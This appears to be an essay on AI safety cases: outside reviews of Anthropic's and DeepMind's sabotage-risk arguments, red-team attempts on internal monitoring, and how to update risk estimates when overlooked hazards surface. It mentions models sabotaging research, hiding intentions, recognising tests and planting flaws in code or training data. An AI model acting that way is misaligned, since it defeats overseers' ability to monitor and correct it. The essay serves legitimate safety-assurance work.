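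The CrowdStrike accident shows that a harmful change can get past a large company's controls. A saboteur with the same access could submit the same change, and would need to hide its purpose only until somebody accepted it. If the damage followed within minutes, tracing it the next day would hardly matter. But the saboteur would have to know which fault would do the damage and make it look innocent, whereas CrowdStrike's staff had no bad intentions for anyone to notice. The accident therefore casts doubt on whether a quick, single act of sabotage requires *top human-level* stealth. It provides much less evidence about how much stealth a model would need to corrupt research over several months.

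Another paper helps explain the omission. In it, DeepMind staff had named mistakes, and risks from many AI systems interacting, as separate categories of danger. The company had therefore recognised that an AI model could cause harm by accident, but the reviewers could not tell whether this safety case was meant to cover such harm. DeepMind could fix this part of the argument by limiting the top claim to scheming and telling readers where it deals with accidents, but that would not answer the point about the other ten components.

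### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much more access to Anthropic than Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had to DeepMind, but has pointed out fewer missing hazards. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's arguments that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about models that automate research and development.

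| Review | Concerns about hazards or pathways | Main concerns about evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Too little attention to a model steering the direction of safety research | The model might hide bad aims without writing about them, or recognise when it was being tested. Anthropic did not explain how hard some kinds of sabotage would be. |
| March 2026 | A missing assumption: no other major developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards | The model might recognise tests. Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of its abilities. |
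| May 2026 | Research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it | A survey of staff was too small and poorly framed. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". |

In October, Anthropic's argument covered nine pathways to catastrophe, and METR agreed that low risk on all nine would mean low sabotage risk overall. METR's final version raised 12 issues, three significant and nine minor. Only one, a minor issue about steering research, concerned a route to harm that Anthropic had neglected. By March, Anthropic had removed leaks that sabotage the developer from the list, leaving eight pathways, and METR accepted that list too. A reviewer who receives a shorter list than before should always ask why an entry was removed.

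The missing assumption identified in the March review also concerned a pathway already on Anthropic's list, sabotage inside other AI developers. METR argued that this pathway would become more dangerous if another developer gave Claude similar work with fewer safeguards, and that Anthropic should therefore have said that its conclusion depended on this not happening.

The May point about research speed concerns a real gap in the hazards that Anthropic considered. Anthropic had argued that the risk from a model automating research in any field was very low. But research can become much faster while people still do a lot of it. Suppose AI does half of a project's work instantly and people do the other half at their usual pace. The project then takes half as long, although it isn't fully automated. Evidence that a model cannot replace researchers therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration.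 METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make, dropped the complaint about the miscounted answer but kept this one.

Later measurements suggest that METR was right to insist. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate METR published in November. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But the field already knew about this hazard, so it is best described as missing from a particular argument.

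METR's assignment partly explains why it raised so few hazards. METR went through Anthropic's claims one by one and rated the evidence and reasoning for each. The ratings in the October review had nine lines on the individual pathways and one on whether those nine were enough. Anthropic's lists may also have been good enough to leave little to add, but this is hard to tell because the review includes no list that METR drew up before reading Anthropic's.

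In 2025 METR also used its access to ask Anthropic to confirm a set of assumptions, including that training had not rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning in ways that might teach it to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised its report. A team with only the public documents could not have obtained this correction, even if it had raised the same question. METR had also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by privately interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published.

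METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, though in May it thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate to establish it. In March, METR was more confident because the public had used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is useful evidence about sudden, visible harm, but much weaker evidence about the two of the eight pathways in which a model hides flaws in code or training data to benefit later models, because those flaws could take months to show.

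Reviewers can also attack the safeguards instead of assessing an argument about them. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses. Both companies already recognised the danger these defences were meant to address, but the exercises suggest that a few weeks with the real system may reveal problems that a longer study of the documents would miss.

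### Listing hazards before reading the developer's list

Siddique's concern about engineers who start from a language model's list applies equally to reviewers who start from a developer's list. If the chat assistant's developer sent its 32-entry log to three outside reviewers, they might find many weak entries without thinking of class C (confirming users' false beliefs).

The developer could instead give each reviewer access to the assistant, some anonymised conversations and the relatives' letters, and ask for a written list of hazards before the reviewers talk to one another. The reviewers would read the log and the staff's description of the system only after handing in their lists. The developer would then add each hazard that only the reviewers had named to the log, or record why it had dismissed that hazard. The overlap between the reviewers' hazards and those the staff had already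 logged would also allow a rough estimate of how many hazards both groups had missed.

Reviewers who know little about a system will produce a generic list of hazards, however independent they are. Nobody outside OpenAI would have thought to ask about the shared service through which its agents communicated in July. It makes sense for reviewers to write one list after a short briefing and another after a few weeks of access, and to keep both. Hazards that appear only on the first list deserve particular attention, because the reviewers may have dropped them either for good reasons or because they had begun to see the system as the staff do.

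The DeepMind reviewers recommend that outsiders assess pathways before reading the developer's case, first alone and then as a group. They did not fully do this themselves, since they had all read DeepMind's case before they brainstormed. Both their analysis and DeepMind's include sabotage of code, perhaps because it is an obvious danger or because the reviewers had just read about it.

The reviewers' limited access had mixed effects. They had to build their own model of the system because DeepMind had not published one, and this work led to some of their best findings. But they could not know whether DeepMind had a fuller private hazard analysis, so some of the gaps they found may exist only in the published version. Time is another obstacle, because a single round of comments took four person-months and a developer about to release a model will want an answer much sooner.

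### Closer access from October 2026

METR had already tried a broader assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk of misalignment in AI agents working inside the companies.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work and wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding and its own. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

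*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data or details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

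Informal contact with staff may be more useful than documents for finding missing hazards. A tester who feels that a model is slightly off might mention it to a METR researcher at the next desk long before anyone writes it down. However, the researcher also needs the skill to interpret such a remark. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important as well.

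A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Authority matters less for finding missing hazards, since a reviewer needs only the freedom to name a hazard and publish it. The social ties may matter more than they would in a financial audit, because even honest reviewers may overlook the same dangers as friends who share their training and read the same papers. Anthropic could partly compensate by adding reviewers from other fields, such as a psychiatrist or an aviation safety engineer.

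METR published its first large assessment after the announcement on 5 November. Bot Mutiny reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took about six person-months, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The staff held about 15 interviews, and METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

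A British parliamentary committee then asked about the removals. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to give the committee the full text and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on much of the evidence and cannot search that evidence for hazards METR might have missed.

A reviewer's conclusions can depend on which version of a report they read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said that a factor above two seemed plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*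 (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer with only the public version would have found it much harder to raise this disagreement about the evidence.

Confidentiality could also prevent people outside the company from learning about a newly found hazard. If METR discovered one that depended on how Anthropic builds its models, other developers with the same weakness might never hear of it, just as United's warning to its own pilots never reached TWA. Developers and reviewers could agree in advance that reviewers may always publish a general description of the hazard, even when the details must stay private.

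## Revising the risk estimate when a new hazard is raised

Once a reviewer or support worker has named class C, in which the chat assistant confirms users' false beliefs, somebody has to redo the risk estimate. The staff had divided all their probability between wrong medical advice (class A, 2%), leaked customer data (class B, 1%) and a quarter without serious harm (97%), so any probability for class C must come from those three. Philosophers of science call a version of this difficulty the problem of new theories, which arises when scientists have divided all their confidence among existing theories and a colleague proposes another.

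### Why ordinary updating cannot add a hazard

The standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence is called conditionalisation. On learning that E is true, a person replaces the probability of each possibility X with

P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E).

Suppose the doctors finish grading the assistant's answers and can rule out harm from class A this quarter. The staff remove its 2% and divide the other figures by 0.98, so class B rises to 1.02% and "no serious harm" to 98.98%. This moves probability between items already on the list, but it can't add class C, because the staff have no figure for "C and E" to put into the formula. Staff who had considered class C and given it a probability of exactly zero couldn't raise it either, since zero divided by P(E) is zero whatever the evidence.

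The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for the opposite case, in which the list of possibilities grows. When a person becomes aware of something new, the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. For any two old possibilities s and t that had a positive probability,

P⁺(s) / P⁺(t) = P(s) / P(t),

where P is the old probability and P⁺ the new one. Conditionalisation also preserves ratios, but among the possibilities that survive as the list shrinks. In the example above, class B and "no serious harm" stood at 1 to 97 both before and after the doctors ruled out class A.

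The argument for the rule uses choices between bets. Suppose a colleague offers the staff one of two tickets. The first pays €100 if class A causes the quarter's first serious harm, and the second pays €200 if class B does. The staff put those chances at 2% and 1%, so each ticket is worth €2 on average and they don't mind which they get. Then they hear of class C. Neither ticket pays if class C causes the harm, so Karni and Vierø assume that the news gives the staff no reason to start preferring either ticket. If the staff still don't mind, then 100 × P⁺(A) = 200 × P⁺(B), so class A must still be twice as likely as class B.

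Karni and Vierø also assume that a person's taste for gambles with known odds stays the same. Experiments cited by Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, found no evidence against this assumption, but they only added outcomes to lotteries and did not introduce participants to ideas that changed how they saw the world.

### Two ways to make room for class C

Suppose the staff read the relatives' letters, go through a sample of long conversations and put class C at 5%. The other figures then depend on which part of the estimate included class C before anyone had named it.

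| | Before | C was inside "no serious harm" | C was outside every listed possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 2% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Class B | 1% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Class C | Not listed | 5% | 5% |
| No serious harm | 97% | 92% | 92.15% |
| Total risk | 3% | 8% | 7.85% |

Refinement means splitting an old possibility into finer ones. If the staff's 97% meant "neither A nor B causes harm", it already covered class C, and they only have to divide it into 5% for harm from C and 92% for no harm from any of the three. Expansion means adding a possibility that none of the old ones covered. The staff then have to take the 5% for C from all the old figures, so they multiply each one by 0.95.

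Refinement suits the assistant better, because the staff probably reached 97% by subtracting the risks they knew about from 100%. Expansion would be the natural choice if they had instead estimated which class the next serious harm would belong to, giving A two-thirds and B one-third. Class C is outside that list, so if it accounts for five-eighths of serious harm, A's share falls to a quarter and B's to an eighth.

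For risks this small, the choice between refinement and expansion makes little difference. If R is the old total and c is the probability of the new hazard, the new total is R + c under refinement and R + c − Rc under expansion. Here the two totals differ by 0.15 percentage points, and both are well over the company's limit of 5%. With an old total of 40% and a new hazard at 30%, the new total would be 70% under refinement and 58% under expansion.

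Karni and Vierø apply the same rule to possibilities that people had considered and ruled out. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. Everybody there knew about the bowls and the fever, but nobody thought that one could lead to the other. Similarly, staff who had listed class C at zero would have to raise it to 5% and multiply every other probability by 0.95, which gives the right-hand column of the table. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the rule to discoveries that also rule out something people had thought possible.

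The rule does not supply the 5%. Karni and Vierø accept this, and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the developer must still choose the most important number by judgement. The decision doesn't require an exact figure, though. The update fails if class C is above 2% under refinement, or about 2.06% under expansion, so reviewers who disagree over whether it is 4% or 8% can still agree to stop the release.

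### When the old figures should change too

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues against the ratio rule with two examples that have the same structure. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. You would probably now think both Bob and the landlord less likely to be the singer, and so think it more likely than before that the singer is a tenant.

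In the second example, somebody is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should each stay at 50%, and only the lion should lose probability. You therefore keep the ratio between the two general possibilities, heads and tails, whereas in the first example you keep the ratio between two specific ones, Bob and the landlord. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will give the right answer in both cases, because they are formally alike.

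A developer can run into the same problem. Suppose the staff know of only one kind of dangerous medical advice, wrong doses, and so put both "wrong dose" and "class A" at 2%. They then discover that the assistant also recommends dangerous diets. If the 2% came from doctors grading answers about doses, wrong doses should stay at about 2% and class A should rise, as the probability of a tenant did. If it came from a record of all medical harm to users, class A should stay at 2% and the share due to doses should fall, as the lion's did. The staff can tell which case applies only if somebody wrote down where the 2% came from.

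Mahtani's own explanation is that people already have attitudes to things they have not consciously considered. A guest on a first visit to what looks like shared housing would be only mildly surprised to learn of a second tenant, while a close friend of the household would be astonished. On this view, their attitudes differed before either thought of a second tenant, and that difference determines how each should revise their probabilities.

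In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson object that discovering a new possibility can change the ratio between the probabilities of old ones. Suppose your partner claims to be working late, but that evening you see them going into your best friend's home. You become convinced the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests they may be planning a surprise party for you. You had never thought of that, and it makes an affair less likely compared with an innocent friendship, which does not seem an irrational change.

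Class C could have a similar effect on class A. Suppose the developer has a monitor that flags conversations in which users object to an answer, so that staff can step in. The developer would put class A at 10% without the monitor, but lowers the estimate to 2% because the monitor caught 80% of dangerous medical errors in tests. The monitor misses class C conversations because users don't object when the assistant agrees with them. Someone then notices that users who want to stop taking a medicine won't object either when the assistant wrongly says that stopping is safe. The tests didn't reveal this because the testers objected to every error.

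If half of the dangerous medical errors are ones that users welcome, the monitor catches 80% of one half and none of the other, or 40% overall. Class A rises from 2% to 6% while class B stays at 1%, so their ratio goes from 2:1 to 6:1. With class C at 5%, the total is 12%, whereas the staff would get 8% if they kept the old ratios. Classes A and B together now exceed the limit even without class C.

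Merely learning that a hazard was overlooked may change the risk estimate. Halpern and Piermont describe a person who sees someone behave oddly and assumes that person is irrational. The observer then becomes aware of a fact they had overlooked, realises they did not fully understand the situation, and finds it more likely that the other person had good reasons. Similarly, if the developer's staff had dismissed a support worker as an alarmist, discovering class C should make them reread that worker's earlier warnings about leaked data, and perhaps raise their risk estimate for class B.

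Schipper asks why anyone should trust the old ratios when the list behind them has turned out to be incomplete, and shows that a little doubt about an estimate can change them. Suppose the staff are 90% confident in an estimate that puts A at 2% and B at 1%, and give the other 10% to a rival that puts A at 1% and B at 2%. Once somebody names class C, the first estimate might be compatible with ten different figures for C, each of which gets 9% of their confidence. The rival might be compatible with only one, which keeps the full 10%. Staff who use the single estimate they trust most would then switch to the rival, although they had learned nothing about doses or data. Averaging the estimates would avoid this switch, keeping A at 1.9% and B at 1.1% throughout, but it would not resolve the more general doubt about whether the old ratios can be trusted.

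### Separating new awareness from new evidence

Defenders of the ratio rule can reply that these examples combine two events, becoming aware of a possibility and then learning something about it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) builds a rule from these two steps. The person extends the old probabilities to the longer list without changing any of them, then conditionalises on the evidence in the ordinary way.

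In Piermont's example, a patient has one of three diseases, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. The doctor explains that the third disease has two variants and that tests have ruled one out. The patient might split the third disease's 25% evenly between the variants, remove the 12.5% for the one ruled out, and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.875. The three diseases then have probabilities of about 57%, 29% and 14%. The first two keep their 2:1 ratio, and only the third, which the tests partly ruled out, becomes less likely.

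Under this rule, the evidence about the monitor can change the old ratios almost without limit. A blind monitor is compatible with harm from class A, harm from class B and a quarter without harm, but none of these outcomes implies that the monitor is blind. Piermont shows that for evidence of this kind, the only remaining constraint is that anything with a probability of zero stays at zero. So the staff can go from 2:1 to 6:1 without breaking the rule, but they can't derive 6:1 from the rule and have to work it out from how the monitor operates.

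Steele and Stefánsson consider the two-step reply artificial. In the surprise party example, nobody tells you anything after you think of the party, so it is hard to say what you learn in the second step. This is a good objection when a person has only thought of a possibility. It matters less for a developer, who usually has letters, test results or logs, and can record separately what changed when somebody named the hazard and what changed when staff read the evidence.

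Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by dividing the revision into different steps. A person first works out how the new list relates to the old one, and only then extends the probabilities. For the assistant, this would mean deciding whether the old 2% referred to wrong doses or to medical advice in general before changing any number.

De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all awareness growth is refinement. Someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems must also leave room for "something else", since the two genres don't cover every book. When short stories occur to them, they split "something else" into short stories and whatever is left. They now distinguish more finely among the same possibilities. On this view, the middle column of the table is correct, provided that the 97% was never a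 claim that nothing else could go wrong.

None of this has produced a rule that everyone accepts. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew examined whether the standard arguments for conditionalisation, the usual rule for responding to new evidence, also yield a rule for responding to new awareness. He found that different arguments support different rules. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson settle for a narrower claim, that the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities stays the same when the discovery favours neither of them. They concede that this nearly follows from their definitions and gives no way to tell when a discovery is neutral.

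Their condition is still a useful check. Staff can go through the 32 entries in the hazard log and check whether class C undermines any of the reasons for each risk estimate. An entry about customers' addresses can probably keep its estimate if that rests on a week of attempts to extract them. Any entry that relies on user complaints, short test conversations or the same monitor needs a new estimate. This takes an afternoon for most logs, and it would have caught the four points that the ratio rule missed.

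### A reserve for hazards nobody has named

The developer could also have prepared for class C before anyone thought of it by setting aside some probability for serious harm from hazards not on the log. Philosophers call such a reserve a catch-all. With a reserve of 3%, the original estimate would have been 2% for class A, 1% for class B, 3% for any other hazard and 94% for no serious harm. The total risk of serious harm would have been 6%, which is over the limit, so the update would have failed.

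Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all, because its contents are unknown. Others have called its probability intractable because, they argue, nobody can judge how well the evidence fits a theory that nobody has written down. De Canson replies that people can know useful things about a possibility without being able to describe it. For example, a book given by a friend who loves experimental literature is quite likely to be neither a novel nor poetry. Physicists who know how many successful theories their predecessors had to abandon have reason to expect that their own will be abandoned too. Some possibilities that people can describe well are just as hard to put a number on.

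A developer's reserve is easier to define than an unwritten theory of physics because it covers serious harm from any unlisted cause. However, staff might not trace harm like that of class C to the assistant.

In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended their own model to people who expect that they may become aware of something new, as Schipper notes. Such people need to judge how likely a discovery is and how bad it would be. The staff could reach 3% by assigning a 60% chance to having missed a dangerous hazard and, if they have, a 5% chance to it causing serious harm this quarter. They could also reach it with 10% and 30%. A team that believes the first pair should search harder before release, since it thinks it has probably missed a hazard, while one that believes the second may benefit more from limiting the damage, for instance by making the update easy to withdraw.

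### Where the number could come from

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that people who have repeatedly been surprised by things they had overlooked have good reason to believe they are overlooking something now. Steele and Stefánsson add that such surprises are more likely in new or complicated situations, and that experience can teach people to recognise those situations. A developer would therefore need a larger reserve for an assistant that has just gained a memory of past conversations than for one with a corrected spelling checker.

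To turn past surprises into a number, the developer can take each serious incident in its history and check whether the hazard was on the log the day before. If a share s of serious harm comes from unlisted hazards and the listed ones carry a risk L, the total is roughly

L / (1 − s).

If L is 3% and s, the share of past incidents that were unlisted, is 50%, the total is 6% and the reserve is 3%. The update stays within the 5% limit only if s is 40% or less. The hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied had missed the type of failure behind 41% of the relevant incidents, a share that would put the assistant's total at about 5.1%. Because the 41% figure comes from one small hospital study, it shows only that a share near 40% is plausible.

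A company will usually have had too few serious incidents to estimate the reserve precisely. If three of its six serious incidents came from unlisted hazards, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 12% to 88%, which puts the reserve between 0.4% and 22%. Pooling incidents with other developers would narrow the range, but only if their products and their searches for hazards are similar. The Good-Turing estimate from support reports also happens to be 3%, but it does not measure the chance of serious harm.

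The evidence is loose enough that a team that knows it has two percentage points left under its limit may well settle on a reserve of 1.9%. Someone outside the team should therefore set the reserve before anyone adds up the listed risks. The developer also needs to find out what its limit was meant to cover. If the board chose 5% because it expected hidden hazards to add about as much risk as the listed ones, a separate reserve would count the hidden hazards twice.

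### Whether the reserve should fall as hazards come to light

If class C was one of the hazards the reserve was meant to cover, its probability should come out of the reserve. Schipper gives the example of a person who expects a red ball with a probability of 50%, a blue one with 25% and a ball of some new colour with 25%. After seeing a green ball, the person might split the 25% for new colours into 6.25% for green and 18.75% for colours still unseen, and leave red and blue unchanged. If the staff had put class C at 2%, they could likewise have taken it from their 3% reserve, leaving 1% in the reserve and the total at 6%.

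Class C's risk is 5%, which is more than the whole 3% reserve, so the reserve was too small. The listed risks now come to 8%. Setting the reserve to zero because the staff have found the missing hazard would repeat the original mistake. Keeping it at 3% would bring the total to 11%.

Finding a hazard also suggests that others remain unfound. Suppose, for example, that the log is missing either one hazard or ten, with equal probability, and that a new search has a 30% chance of finding each missing hazard.

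| Hazards found by the new search | Average number still missing |
|---|---|
| Before the search | 5.5 |
| None | 1.3 |
| One | 2.6 |
| Two | 8 |

Suppose a safety case has missed either one hazard or ten, with equal probability, and a search has a 30% chance of finding each. The team's reserve, its allowance for hazards still missing, should start at the expected number, 5.5. If the search finds nothing, it is very unlikely that ten were missing. Finding one hazard leaves more doubt than finding none. If the search finds two, there must have been ten, so eight remain and the reserve should be larger than before the search. The reserve should therefore fall when a good search finds little and rise when it finds more than the team expected. An empty search by a poor method should hardly change it. If the chance of finding each hazard were 1%, finding nothing would lower the expected number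 still missing only from 5.5 to about 5.3.

Schipper's prediction rule for new kinds of problem allows either pattern, depending on α, the weight it gives to past discoveries. When α is zero, the chance of a new kind declines steadily whatever the reports contain. For the earlier figures of 200 reports in 30 kinds, with α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the chance that the next report shows a new kind of problem is 7.96%. If it does, the chance for the report after that rises to 8.17%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 7.92%. A discovery raises the estimate whenever α is greater than the current chance of a new kind. The developer can choose α by checking which value would have best predicted its past discoveries.

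### Precaution

Grant and Quiggin tied their argument about past surprises to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. The principle gives no guidance when it is applied equally to every option, since an old version of the assistant can have unrecognised hazards too. It becomes useful when some options have more potential for surprises than others, because each option can then have its own reserve.

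Suppose the old version's listed risks total 3.5%, half a point more than the update's, because the update corrects some wrong doses. If a year of use justifies a reserve of only 1% for the old version, its total risk is still lower, at 4.5% compared with 6% for the update. The developer could also give the update to a tenth of users for three months and keep the rest on the old version. If risk is roughly proportional to the number of users, the total comes to 4.65%. That is within the limit and 0.15 points higher than keeping everyone on the old version, and it lets the developer see the update in real use.

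These figures assume that staff would probably have learned of hazards in the old version during its year of use. If the support desk has not read relatives' letters about that version, a year with few reported problems is poor evidence that it has few hidden hazards, and its reserve should be closer to the update's.

Precaution can also prevent good decisions. Steele and Stefánsson recall that Australia released a foreign moth in the 1920s to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. A planner might have considered whether the moth would eat the cactus but never whether it would also eat native plants. Other imported species did become pests in Australia, but this one destroyed the cactus. A reserve for unrecognised hazards large enough to prevent every such release would have prevented this successful one too.

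## Writing and maintaining a case that admits it may be incomplete

A developer that sets aside a reserve for unidentified hazards has admitted that its hazard log may be incomplete. It still has to state this in the safety case in a form the release manager can use, and decide in advance what to do when someone identifies a new hazard.

### Indefeasibility

Bloomfield and Rushby hold safety cases to a standard called indefeasibility, which comes from the theory of knowledge. Rushby's *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020) explains it with a story by Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that shows two o'clock and believes that it is two. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She had a reason for her belief, but learning that the clock had stopped would have undermined that reason. A justification is indefeasible if no fact exists that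 would undermine it. Nobody can check that, so Rushby sets a weaker requirement that the people writing the case pursue doubts until they cannot imagine any new information that would change the verdict.

What staff can imagine is a weak test for an unrecognised hazard. The staff could not imagine information about class C, in which the chat assistant confirms users' false beliefs, before someone had named it. An unimaginative team would pass this test most easily, so a reviewer also needs to know what the team did to find things it had not imagined.

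Rushby distinguishes two ways evidence can fail to support an argument. If doctors graded 500 answers and the staff wanted more certainty, the doctors could grade 5,000. But if the doctors graded answers from the wrong version of the assistant, grading ten times as many would not help. Missing a hazard is a failure of the second kind, which Rushby calls "noetic" and wants eliminated, whereas the first kind only needs managing.

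In *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, Rushby answers the objection that nobody can know they have thought of everything. He argues that safety case writers can turn this doubt into a question about evidence, and he insists that this is not a trick. The writers state the completeness claim as a condition of the argument and support it with evidence about the method, how diligently the team applied it, and how well it has worked before.

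Much of this evidence supports the claim that the team searched carefully more than the claim that the log is complete. Careful teams also miss hazards that their description of the system leaves out, so suppose a spotless record of the search has a probability of 0.9 if the log is complete and 0.8 if it is not. On the measure of evidence used earlier, the record scores 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06, which is very weak support for completeness. Diligence is still worth checking, because a careless record would count heavily against the log, but it is a poor reason to believe that class C does not exist.

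Past results are better evidence. Rushby suggests reading 90% confidence in a case as a forecast that, of ten systems evaluated in the same way, at most one would ever suffer a critical failure. To support that figure from experience alone, with 95% confidence, a developer would need 29 earlier cases without a serious omission, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. An AI developer that began writing safety cases in 2024 is unlikely to have 29 comparable ones, and some omissions in those it has may not have come to light yet. A developer can get quicker but rougher evidence by withholding known hazards from the team and counting how many it finds.

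Civil aviation has a software safety record that AI lacks. According to Rushby, no civil aircraft has had a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the strictest level of the industry's standard. He maintains this after the two Boeing 737 Max crashes because the flight-control software apparently met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. This is a fair defence of the programming standard, but wrong requirements are aviation's nearest equivalent of a hazard missing from a safety case, so the record is much weaker evidence that engineers find every hazard.

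Rushby also accepts that the approach works only where people can list the possibilities. Machine learning systems don't meet that condition, because engineers cannot work out a system's behaviour from its design. He considers lowering the standard of evidence, or giving up on indefeasibility and learning from crashes instead. He prefers to keep the standard and add monitoring and backups, because the standard obliges people to try to think of everything.

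### Drafting the branch for the assistant

The assistant's staff should not claim that their log is complete, because their own estimates suggest that eight to ten hazards are missing. Fortunately, they don't need to. The company accepts a total risk of 5% and the listed hazards account for 3%, so a weaker claim is enough:

hazards missing from the log add no more than two percentage points to this quarter's risk.

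This can be true even if the log lacks ten minor hazards. The staff could support it with four subclaims:

1. The description that both teams worked from matches how people will use this version.
2. Both teams worked through the whole description.
3. Staff recorded every hazard they dismissed or ruled out of scope, and an outsider found the reasons sound.
4. If a serious hazard is still missing, the limits on the release will keep its risk within two points.

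Rushby cites a theorem that helps to show where such an argument is weakest. If the subclaims together imply the claim, the doubt about the claim is no greater than the sum of the doubts about the subclaims. For example, if the doubts about four subclaims were 15%, 3%, 5% and 12% (invented figures), the doubt about the claim would be at most 35%. Another audit of the teams' records could lower that limit by at most three percentage points. Comparing the description with real conversations, or tightening the limits on the release, could lower it far more.

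The staff then attach evidence and open defeaters to each subclaim:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater still open |
|---|---|---|
| The description matches real use | A random sample of conversations with the previous version | 4% of real conversations last over an hour, and testers tried none that long |
| The teams worked through it | Two separate lists and the records behind them | Both teams used the same description |
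| The dismissals are sound | Minutes of meetings and an outsider's review | Staff may have dismissed hazards without writing them down |
| The limits would contain a missing hazard | A rollback drill and a plan for staged release | Some harm takes weeks to appear, or looks unrelated to the assistant |

Reviewers can use the types of defeater as prompts to find more defeaters. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim, as when a support worker reports a serious hazard that is not on the log. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. For example, the teams' agreement proves little if they shared a description. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, as when the sample of conversations comes from last year's users. In 2025, Usman Gohar and others sorted the defeaters they found in 20 years of research into seven broad categories. Like any checklist, such a list can leave things out,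 but it helps a reviewer who would otherwise stop after two or three familiar complaints.

### Defeater cards

A defeater is of little use if the next reader cannot tell what the concern was. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain in *Defeater Cards* that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They drew on 46 papers to list 16 things that a record of a defeater should contain, grouped under six questions.

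One of their example cards concerns a drone that combines radar, optical and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The safety case assumed that using several sensors would make detection more reliable. In some light conditions the sensors disagreed, and the drone alternated between avoiding an object and ignoring it. In two of eight test flights, it began to evade too late. The card also records that the proposed fix is not available for every model of drone and that some risk of missing an aircraft remains.

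"The log may be incomplete" is as vague as the defeaters that Gohar and colleagues criticise. The assistant's staff could turn part of it into a card like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The tests may not apply to long conversations. 4% of real conversations last over an hour, and no test did. |
| Why? | The assistant may behave differently after an hour. Staff have no evidence either way. |
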